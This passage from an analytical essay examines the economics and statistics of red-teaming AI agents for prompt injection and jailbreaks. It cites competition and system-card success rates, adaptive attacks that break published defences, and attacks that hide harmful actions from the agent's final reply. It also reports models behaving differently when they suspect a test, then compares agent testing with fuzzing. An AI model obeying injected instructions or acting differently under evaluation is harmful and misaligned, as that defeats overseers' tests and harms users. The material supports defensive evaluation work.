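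The researchers conclude that large budgets are often inefficient because most gains come early. Their stricter measure, which counts only fully detailed harmful answers, doesn't support this for the strongest model. By that measure, the success rate was 28 per cent after 10 attempts, 46 per cent after 50 and 72 per cent after 100. The last 50 attempts added more than the 40 before them, and a tester who stopped at 50 would have missed over a third of the successes found within 100.

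Zhou also found that the results depended on the target. Success levelled off by the third round in three of four set-ups against the weaker of the two auditors, but was still rising after the fifth round in all four against the stronger one. A budget large enough for a weak target may therefore end a test of a strong one too early.

Kassianik and colleagues measured budgets in dollars. With a limit of $0.80 per exercise, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76 per cent of the attack exercises at an average cost of $1.03 per solved exercise. Raising the limit to $2.10 increased its success rate to 86 per cent, but the additional solutions cost about $4.60 each. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19 percentage points from the same increase, while GPT-5.5 gained less than three because it had already solved most exercises cheaply.

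The same study tested defence by having agents search security logs to answer 31 questions about two recorded break-ins. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success depends more on careful use of tools than on budget. DeepSeek v4 Flash did not improve when its spending limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10, and a separate run with a $4.20 limit raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent.

The evidence for a general difference between attack and defence is weak. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on defence from the higher spending limit and 2.6 on attack. DeepSeek v4 Flash spent less in total in the $4.20 run ($39) than in the $2.10 run (about $44), so the comparison tested a higher limit and is little evidence of the effect of higher spending. The questions are also old and public, and three of the models earned at least half the points without looking at any logs.

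For a firm with a backlog of findings, the price of defensive work may matter more than how that work responds to a larger budget. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 94 per cent of the points on a set of questions for $29 in model and search fees. If AI could triage attacks on an agent as cheaply, the cost of handling them would fall along with the price of attempts. But the questions all had known answers, which decisions about refund rules often lack.

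Safeguards on AI models can also affect what a tester pays. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs of the attack exercises, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 9 to 87 per cent, although other conditions may have changed between the runs. A firm without verified access may have to use a less suitable model, even to attack its own agent.

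### Prices over time and against stronger models

None of these studies repeated the same test over several years at current prices. Yuan and colleagues came closest by running the same attack program against successive OpenAI models. The program needed an average of 94 queries per success on GPT-5.1 and 221 on GPT-5.2, and its success rate fell from 100 to 88 per cent. Wang and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5 implies a price of about a cent per query. At that rate, the price of a success rose from about $1 to about $2, excluding the attacker's own computing costs. A second program needed 52 queries per success on GPT-5.1 and 85 on GPT-5.2, and its success rate fell from 70 to 44 per cent.

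These figures hold the attacker fixed, but attackers also improve. Wang and colleagues gave PIMiner's notes, which an expensive model had produced, to an attacker running on the inexpensive model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker's success rate against GPT-4o mini rose from 14 to 52 per cent. A proper price series would require running each year's best attacker against that year's best agents, on the same tasks and at list prices.

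Prices also vary widely between targets of a similar age. PIMiner's two successes against Claude Opus 4.5 took about 500 attempts, or 250 each. At 9 cents per attempt, a success would have cost about $22. This estimate is rough because the 9 cents is a minimum from training, when PIMiner's model reasoned at greater length than in the tests. With only two successes, luck could also have greatly changed the result.

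Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 attacks that had worked on gpt-oss-120B and ran them unchanged on other models. The attacks succeeded 70 per cent of the time on GPT-5, 17.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attacker who adapted them to the Claude models would probably have succeeded more often, so the low rates don't show that those models are expensive to break.

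Developers have since released stronger models than any of these targets, and these prices may not apply to them. But even $22 per successful attack is less than a hundredth of the $2,500 the retailer spends to handle one weakness. Attacks would have to become far more expensive to account for most of the cost.

### What the prices leave out

A subscription can make testing look cheaper than it would be for a company. PIMiner's $20 figure depends on a flat-rate plan that covered $127 of usage. A firm that tests its agent after every change could exceed such a plan's limits and have to pay list prices.

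None of the prices include the researchers' time. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spent two weeks adapting PIMiner to a firm's own agent, the labour would cost $8,000, more than 50 times the full cost of training it.

The researchers used ready-made benchmarks, which spared them most of the set-up that a deployer has to do for its own agent. PIMiner also received feedback after each attempt on whether it had succeeded. A firm can give its own tester this information, but an outside criminal may not have it, so the same attack could cost the criminal more.

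The scoring model counts some failed attacks as successes. When Yuan and colleagues had five people review 200 answers, their majority verdict differed from the model's on about 9 per cent of the answers it had counted as successful attacks. Even correct scores wouldn't show whether an agent that withstands the attacks is safe to deploy.

None of these prices includes the cost of repairs. The three-hour test of Llama Scout produced 573 findings, and one person spending ten minutes on each would need more than two working weeks just to read them. In a later stage of Zhou's experiments, the attacker produced 438 successful variants of malicious skills. It is unclear from that count how many separate repairs the auditors would need.

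## Experiments on what a passed test shows

When a cheap test finds nothing, the firm has no repairs to pay for and learns something about how often similar attacks succeed. How much it learns depends on the number of attempts and how closely they resemble a real attacker's.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, and smaller when p is higher. If all n attempts fail, the tester can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n. For example, if the retailer makes 10,000 attempts on its refund agent and none succeeds, the upper limit on p is about 0.03 per cent, or 300 successes per million hostile attempts.

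For a fixed budget, the upper limit on the rate falls in proportion to the cost of each attempt. At $0.05 each, the 10,000 attempts cost $500. People charging $5 per attempt would make 100 attempts for the same money, and a clean result would only show that the rate is below 3 per cent.

The same arithmetic gives a minimum price for breaking in. An attacker who succeeds at most three times in 10,000 needs at least 3,333 tries on average, which cost about $167 at the retailer's price per attempt. This minimum is always a third of what the retailer spent on its clean run. To be confident that a break-in costs at least $2,500, as in the earlier example, the retailer would need 150,000 clean attempts, costing $7,500.

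These figures hold only if the scorer detects every success. If it detects only half, the limit for 10,000 attempts doubles to 0.06 per cent.

They also assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true. In CAISI's January 2025 tests, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate only from 57 to 80 per cent. If each try had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Attacks on some tasks must have failed all 25 times, while attacks on others succeeded easily. Testers therefore learn less from repeating attacks on one task than from spreading the same number over many tasks.

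Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports that testers made ten attack attempts in each of 110 simulated browser environments, and that none succeeded with all safeguards on. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.27 per cent. If the ten attempts in each environment always succeeded or failed together, the sample is effectively 110 attempts, and the limit is 2.7 per cent.

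A larger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. A thief picks the most promising approach, revises it after each refusal and may use a method the tester never thought of. If that method works half the time, 10,000 failed attempts with other methods would not reveal it. A thief who succeeds will also repeat the attack, so there could be far more than 300 successes in a million attempts.

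### Published defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* measured how misleading results from fixed attacks can be. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, let it adapt to the results and gave it ample computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

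Some of the defences protected agents in AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI also used. Two of them, which make the user's real instructions more prominent, had let through as few as 1 per cent of the framework's ready-made attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95 per cent of the time. For a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with ready-made attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. Running more of the ready-made attacks would have measured the 1 or 2 per cent more precisely without revealing that adaptive attacks usually succeed.

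Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. One defence runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and compares its actions in the two runs. An attacker who knew nothing about this defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one who knew exactly how it worked.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, people succeeded in every case and an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. An agent can therefore pass an automated test and still be vulnerable to a human attacker. The result doesn't show that a typical person beats the automated search, because people were credited with a case if any one of them broke it. Automated attackers have improved since 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

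The defences that failed in these experiments may still be useful to a firm. The researchers did not consider how much effort each attack took, and some of their attackers could see a filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. They acknowledge that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. A defence that raises the cost of a break-in from $1 to $1,000 may be well worth buying, even if a well-funded laboratory can defeat it.

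### Public competitions

Competitions test agents against many people with different ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt-injection contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

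The participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts. The models' failure rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test of 100 such attempts on Opus 4.5 would find no failures about 60 per cent of the time. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so a tester who used only the other 24 would have seen no failures.

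Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. This is consistent with the flattening discovery curve assumed for the refund agent, because that curve tracks distinct weaknesses, while the competition counted successful attacks. Participants who found a trick could use it again in other scenarios. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant wrote them all, so the competition might have missed the trick without that person.

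The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A deployer who saves money by developing attacks on a weak model may therefore see them all fail on a strong one, which is little evidence that the strong model can resist attacks developed against it.

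The success rates could overstate or understate how often real attacks would succeed. It helped participants to see the conversation beforehand and know exactly which action to cause, but they had only one message in which to cause it. An earlier Gray Swan challenge, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also included attacks over several messages. In one, a user talked a medical assistant into disclosing another patient's records, which is closer to what a dishonest customer would try on a refund agent.

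Gray Swan has repeated the prompt-injection competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The same report describes a three-week successor that targets production agents, including the software around the model. Reflection, which co-sponsors the new competition, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. Testing production agents would fill an important gap, since a simulated scenario may lack the real product's safeguards and permissions.

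### Injection rates in system cards

Developers now publish some of these rates in system cards, the documents that report a new model's test results. Anthropic's card of September 2026 reports a test with 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time with one attempt, 0.7 per cent with ten and 1.0 per cent with 15. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, had a rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24 and 53 per cent.

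*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on an older benchmark the rate for 100 attempts was 4.8 per cent for that model and up to 75.6 per cent for others.

Attack success rates for the best models have fallen a long way since 2025, although no single test covers the whole period. CAISI's 57 per cent and Fable 5.1's 0.1 per cent are both first-attempt rates, but the attacks and tasks were different. Comparisons over shorter periods are more reliable. The Decoder reported that on one version of the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The real improvement is probably smaller, because participants had written some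 of the attacks specifically against the older model.

The improvement is uneven across tasks. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. In the September card's computer-use test, 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when the attack came through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content.

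A better attacker can undo much of the apparent progress. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and then ran it 200 times on each. For the September card, it also built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The probes are an extra safeguard that checks incoming text for planted instructions.

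| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on | Scenarios breached with probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The stronger attacker reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. A deployer choosing between them on the original results would have picked Opus 5, which did much worse against the stronger attacker. The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in every scenario.

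Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because the attacker practised on the scenarios it was scored on. A real attacker would know less about the target, and repeated failures may expose the attack. The high rates therefore don't predict losses well. They are more useful as evidence that the original attacker's low rates reflected its own limits as well as the models' strength.

The Fable 5.1 results also show why a deployer should test the whole product. A filter passes requests it flags as possibly dangerous to the older Opus 4.8. It did this with about 64 per cent of requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack went through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, which would put its own rate below about 0.11 per cent, though the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests. A customer faces the combined rate of 57 per cent, or 13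 per cent with the probes on.

### Training to the test

A developer that knows which attacks a test contains can train its model against them, and the score may then improve much more than the model's resistance to new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. The problem arises even when a developer acts in good faith. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks that worked on its own models so that it can fix the weaknesses, but those attacks then become a poor test of its next model.

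A change in Gray Swan's benchmark shows how quickly a score can go out of date. In July 2026, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 2.8 per cent for Fable 5. By 1 September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its comparison, and the rates were 4.8 and 6.5 per cent. The September runs also sent some requests to an older model, but for Fable 5 the redirected requests failed slightly less often than those it answered itself, so this probably doesn't explain the rise. The new attacks may have been better, or the models may have learned to resist the old ones in particular, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

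The usual remedy is to keep part of the test secret and replace it often. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software but withheld most of the attacks, gave the full set to the British and American institutes, and plan new scenarios for each round. Anthropic's browser test uses environments that were not part of its models' training. A deployer can do the same on a small scale. If the retailer has 1,000 attacks, it can use 800 to design its fixes and hold back 200. If none of those 200 succeeds, that implies a success rate below 1.5 per cent for attacks of that kind. Once the retailer has used the 200 to design a fix, it needs new ones, which would cost $10 at $0.05 each.

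An adaptive attacker is another remedy, because it writes new attacks for each target, so there is no fixed list for the agent to learn. But a developer can also train an agent against a particular attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that in research on image classifiers, training gave real protection only when the attacks were regenerated throughout the process, and only against the kinds of attack used. A developer that hardens its agent with its own attacking model, as OpenAI does, therefore needs a different attacker to judge the result.

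Competition attacks can also bias a comparison in the other direction. Participants tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not included. For this reason, Anthropic's card leaves out models that recent competitions had targeted.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's audit results for Claude Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 successor to Mythos 5.1. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. The audits looked for misbehaviour in general, so they don't show how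 awareness affects a model's response to prompt injection. If an agent is warier of planted text when it suspects a test, a passed test makes it look safer than it is. The retailer can reduce this risk by making its test orders and customers hard to tell from real ones.

### Finding a weakness, confirming a fix and ruling out the rest

A single successful attack, once a person has confirmed it, proves that a weakness exists. This proof requires no assumptions about how attackers behave, and later failed attacks don't invalidate it.

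To show that a known weakness is gone, the retailer has to rerun the attack many times. If an attack that once succeeded fails in all 60 reruns, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent, with the same confidence, takes 300 failed reruns, which would cost the retailer $15. These results cover only the exact attack tested. A customer who claimed that a manager had approved a refund may next claim that the payment department did, so the retailer also has to test new variants, and it can't list them all.

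An agent can withstand any number of attacks and still have weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that evaluators can at most try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. A report of a passed test is therefore more informative if it states who attacked, what they knew, what budget they had, and whether they could adapt.

For some outcomes, a firm doesn't have to rely on tests that sample the model's behaviour. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. An engineer can check a fixed rule in the payment software, such as a block on refunds to new addresses, by reading a few lines of code. But that rule doesn't stop customers from getting refunds to their usual address for goods they never returned. The retailer still depends on the agent's judgement for that decision, and tests can only sample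 that judgement.

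## What happened when fuzzing became cheap

Fuzzing has the longest record of what happens when running tests becomes almost free but the work around them does not. Free fuzzers have existed since around 1990, and since 2016 Google has also supplied the computing for important open-source projects. People still had to write the test code, sort the crashes and fix the bugs, until AI began to take over parts of that work in 2023. Programs, computers and fuzzers all changed over the same period, so the record isn't a controlled experiment, but it covers far more tests than any study of AI agents.

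### From random characters to a free service

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed random characters to almost 90 standard programs on each of six versions of the Unix operating system. They crashed 24 to 33 per cent of the programs, even though one of the six versions had gone through commercial product testing. Their study, published in 1990, gave fuzzing its name. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the tests in 1995 in *Fuzz Revisited*. Every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, but failure rates were still significant.

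*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* reports that, decades later, the same simple technique still crashed or hung 9 of 74 programs on Linux, 12 of 76 on macOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD. Some of the bugs had been in the code for many years. Anyone with an ordinary computer could have found them, so the price of test inputs can't explain why they lasted so long.

AFL, a free fuzzer released in 2013, made each input more likely to expose a bug. Programs tend to reject random text early, so AFL starts with sample inputs. It repeatedly picks one, changes it slightly and runs the program on the result. It reports inputs that crash the program, and keeps those that reach code that no earlier input reached so it can change them further. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes this loop as a search for inputs that cover as much of the program as possible.

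In 2014, the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL became public. It had gone unfixed for two years and let attackers read private data from the memory of about two million web servers. Fuzzing can find this kind of flaw, and Heartbleed has since become a standard demonstration for fuzzers. In 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software. A project supplies build instructions and fuzz targets, the small pieces of code that connect a fuzzer to the part of the program it tests. Google then runs the fuzzers, removes duplicate crashes, reports the rest privately and checks whether each fix works.

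*OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reports that the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day after five months. Ding and Le Goues give later counts, as do Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*.

| Data up to | Projects | Findings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities | Chang and colleagues |
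| October 2020 | 316 | 23,907 bug reports | Ding and Le Goues |
| January 2025 | 1,288 | 72,660 bug reports, 56,173 of them marked as fixed | Shirai and colleagues |

### Why each new bug costs more

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how the results depend on computing power. They ran AFL and Google's LibFuzzer on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Most of the programs came from OSS-Fuzz, and 25 came from a standard test set in which each program has a known vulnerability.

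They simulated extra machines by recording when each discovery occurred and compressing the timeline, treating an hour on one machine as half an hour on two. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and lose no time to coordination, so adding real machines would help less than it did in the simulation.

Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. With 512 machines, fuzzing took less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

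In the same amount of time, each doubling of machines found roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of vulnerabilities found. On the standard test set, this pattern explained more than 97 per cent of the variation. Extra machines helped less on some programs. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

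The reason is that some bugs are far rarer than others. If a random input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding it within n inputs is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. This is close to one when pᵢ is well above 1/n and close to zero when it is well below. Suppose one input in two triggers the first bug, one in four the second, one in eight the third, and so on. After n inputs, the fuzzer will have found about log₂(n) bugs, and each doubling of n adds about one more. This is the discovery curve assumed for the refund agent. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs of widely varying rarity and found the same pattern.

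The pattern doesn't hold if only one bug is left or if all the remaining bugs are equally hard to find. It can also change partway through. A three-month run on the XML library libxml2 covered new code at one steady rate per doubling, then, after a sudden rise, at another.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the cost of finding more bugs with a hypothetical case. Google finds nothing new after a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines, so it spends a month on 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed them, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google used, would have at most about a 15 per cent chance of finding one. That figure looks too low. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so five bugs per hundredfold is about three-quarters of a bug per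 doubling, and the chance of finding at least one would be closer to half. On either estimate, the attacker would pay for 5 million machines for a month and could expect to find less than one bug.

This protection covers only the bugs that the developer has fixed. Because rediscovering bugs takes little computing power, an attacker with a small fraction of the developer's machines can soon find a common bug that is still unfixed.

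Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) later claimed in *UniFuzz* that their tool, since renamed UltraFuzz, scales better than linearly and might threaten Böhme and Falk's law. They compared many processor cores with a single core that ran longer to use the same total computing time. The tool covered 1.09 times as many paths through the code on 4 cores as on one, and 1.28 times as many on 128 cores.

The gain seems to come from a quirk in AFL, which spends more effort on an input that has just led to a new path. When two cores reach the same path at once, both inputs get the extra effort. This makes AFL a somewhat better fuzzer, but the comparison held total computing fixed, so it doesn't show that a larger total would find new bugs with less computing per bug than Böhme and Falk measured.

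Practitioners who responded to Böhme and Falk's results drew two lessons. One was to improve the fuzzer instead of adding machines, since a better method can reduce the work needed to reach new code by orders of magnitude. The other was that "fuzzing everything a little" is effective, because the first bugs in any program are the easiest to find. Similarly, a firm with ten unrelated agents that each follow the refund agent's curve would find about ten weaknesses if it made 1,000 attempts on one agent, but about 66 if it made 100 on each.

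### What continuous running added

Shirai and colleagues studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects that had used OSS-Fuzz for at least a year. A session typically lasts about ten minutes, and most projects have one a day. Fuzzing found a bug in 36 per cent of projects in the first session and 20 per cent in the second. By the 26th session the share was below 5 per cent, and it then stayed around a median of 2.19 per cent.

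Most of the bugs found early had built up before anyone fuzzed the code. But fuzzing still found bugs after thousands of sessions. At a rate of 2.19 per cent per session, a project that runs one session a day would find a bug on about eight days a year.

Many of the bugs found later probably come from changes to the program. Coverage, the share of code that the tests reach, had risen in 52 per cent of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 21 per cent of those that didn't. It had also fallen more often in the sessions that found a bug, which can happen when developers add a lot of code that the fuzzer doesn't reach. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent changes had introduced 77 per cent of the bugs that fuzzing found. They recommend running longer sessions in the early days and after large changes, rather than fuzzing for the same time every day.

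The figures weight all bugs equally, whether or not an attacker could exploit them. The projects are also prominent and have careful developers, so a typical program might yield more bugs.

Continuous fuzzing also found bugs soon after developers introduced them. Ding and Le Goues found a median of 5 days from introduction to detection and, for the bugs that developers fixed, 5.3 days from detection to repair. In an earlier study of vulnerabilities in general, the median time from introduction to repair was 438 days. The comparison favors fuzzing because the fuzzing figures cover only bugs that fuzzing found, but the difference is very large.

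Repairs were less complete. At the time of the study, 22 per cent of the bugs had no verified fix, and half of these had been open for more than 437 days. Reproducibility made the largest difference. About 13 per cent of the bugs were flaky, so the same input didn't reliably trigger them. Developers had left 86 per cent of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The flaky bugs they did fix took a median of 43 days, compared with 5 days for the others.

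Leaving a bug unfixed can also make further testing less productive, because some bugs crash a program so often that the fuzzer rarely reaches the code behind them. These made up 11 per cent of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for this problem. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 for other bugs. An agent that grants a refund to anyone who claims a manager's approval presents the same problem, because an automated attacker may keep reporting that trick instead of finding others.

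Many projects also went through long quiet periods and then received a burst of reports, which Ding and Le Goues warn can overwhelm developers. A team with enough staff for the average number of reports would still fall behind after a burst.

### The work that free computing left over

OSS-Fuzz provides free computing, but that covers only the time spent running a fuzzer. Google divides the full process of setting up and using one into five steps: drafting a fuzz target, getting it to compile, running it and correcting obvious mistakes, running it for longer and sorting the crashes, and fixing the vulnerabilities.

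A fuzz target for an image library, for example, passes the fuzzer's raw bytes as an image file to the function that opens such files. Whoever writes it has to know which functions an attacker could reach and in what order the library expects programs to call them. If nobody writes a target for a function, the fuzzer may run billions of inputs without ever calling it.

When fuzz targets don't keep up with the code, fuzzing tests a shrinking share of it, as happened with the encryption library Mbed TLS. Shirai and colleagues examined 2,247 coverage reports for the library and found that the code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer reached hardly changed. They also cite a study of why fuzzers stop reaching new code, which attributed 61.7 per cent of the obstacles to the design of the fuzz target, a problem that adding machines would not fix.

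Targets can also contain bugs. The security research team FuzzingBrain audited 586 OSS-Fuzz targets and submitted 53 corrections. When the team published *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, 45 of these had been verified or merged. Repairing faulty targets exposed two bugs in the libraries they test, one of which had been in OpenSSL for 25 years.

Fuzzing experts surveyed by Nourry and colleagues, whose work Shirai and colleagues summarise, also had trouble configuring, compiling and using fuzzers. Nourry and colleagues concluded that these difficulties keep ordinary developers from adopting fuzzing. An industry report cited by Ding and Le Goues found that developers needed training to write fuzz targets.

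Google recognised early that free computing might not be enough, and in May 2017 it announced rewards for projects that joined OSS-Fuzz. Microsoft released its own fuzzing platform, OneFuzz, as free software in 2020 and ended the project in 2023. OSS-Fuzz's 1,288 projects are a small part of all open-source software, partly because Google accepts only widely used or critical projects. The count therefore doesn't measure how many developers would refuse a free service because of the work involved.

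### AI takes over some of the work

Google began using language models to write fuzz targets in 2023. At first, the models drafted a target and fixed compilation errors. By November 2024, they could also fix errors that appeared when the target ran, and sort the resulting crashes. The new targets reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

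The targets exposed 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, and Google thinks the existing human-written targets could not have found it. Another was in a cJSON function that already had a human-written target, so even code that a fuzzer had reached could still contain bugs. These discoveries fit the view that fuzzing had been limited by a shortage of targets rather than computing power.

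FuzzingBrain later generated 472 targets in two weeks for 58 libraries used by Chrome. The campaign led to 30 vulnerability reports, or about one for every 16 targets. Another 52 crashes failed the team's internal checks. Had the team reported them too, they would have made up nearly two-thirds of the reports and wasted maintainers' time.

In July 2026, Google extended the automation to repairs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz now passes the details of a crash to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input and still passes its other tests. The service covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++ programs. During the trial phase, Google's engineers also review every patch, so the patches still take human time,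 but some of that work has moved from the maintainers to Google's staff.

Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. They don't report how many of CodeMender's patches maintainers have accepted, so it is too early to say how much the service reduces handling costs.

AI can also search for bugs by reading the code. Kilian and Ingram say that such scanners often produce many false positives, and that continuously scanning large repositories with frontier models is "too expensive for most projects" to do themselves. They give no price, and they work on the fuzzing service they recommend instead.

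*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) provides a better test of the two methods. It compares the fuzzer Fuzzilli with Google's AI system BigSleep on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, from April to September 2026. The fuzzer filed 178 vulnerability reports and the AI filed 95. After Groß removed duplicates, reports of intended behaviour and reports that no fix referred to, 37 vulnerabilities remained from the fuzzer and 45 from the AI.

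Only 25 per cent of the specific bugs overlapped. Matching reports in this way tends to miss some overlap, and the figure was about 60 per cent in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. By either estimate, each method found many vulnerabilities that the other missed, and Groß recommends using both. He could not compare the cost per bug, because Google had not tuned either system to minimise it.

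Checking remains the bottleneck when AI finds bugs by reading code. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but its staff could review only about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if no new ones arrived. Google stopped accepting some outside reports on its open-source software after a surge of invalid AI-generated ones (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

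Anthropic has responded with a free scanning service that sends reports to volunteer projects without human review. Maintainers get the findings sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* therefore recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities.

### From crashes to agents' actions

Much of fuzzing's history probably applies to AI agents. The first tests of an untested agent should find the most weaknesses, and later tests should concentrate on changes to its tools, model or instructions. A simulated workplace is the agent's equivalent of a fuzz target. If the retailer's sandbox leaves out the tool that changes a customer's address, no amount of testing there will expose a weakness in that tool. AI could also make these simulations cheaper to write.

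An attempt on an agent still costs far more than a fuzzing input. At $0.05 per attempt, matching the 10 trillion inputs that OSS-Fuzz ran in a day would cost $500 billion. Agent testers therefore can't rely as much on volume, and they depend more on how well the attacker chooses its attempts. Böhme and Falk's law describes fuzzers that vary their inputs at random, so it may not hold for an attacker that learns from each refusal.

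Agents also lack a signal as clear as a crash. Kilian and Ingram put the false-positive rate of OSS-Fuzz's reports near zero, but even this depends on good fuzz targets and checks. The 52 crashes that FuzzingBrain dropped are evidence of that dependence.

The retailer can come closest to fuzzing when it can write a policy as a fixed check, such as "no refund may exceed the price paid." It can then run thousands of attempts and review only those that break the rule. Each disputed claim that a parcel never arrived still needs its own judgement.

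Intermittent failures also need different treatment in AI agents. OSS-Fuzz usually ignores a crash it can't reproduce, unless the crash appears very often, which saves developers from chasing faults that may not exist. A retailer that tested its agent this way would discard many real weaknesses, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs.

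## What bug bounty markets show about the price of finding flaws

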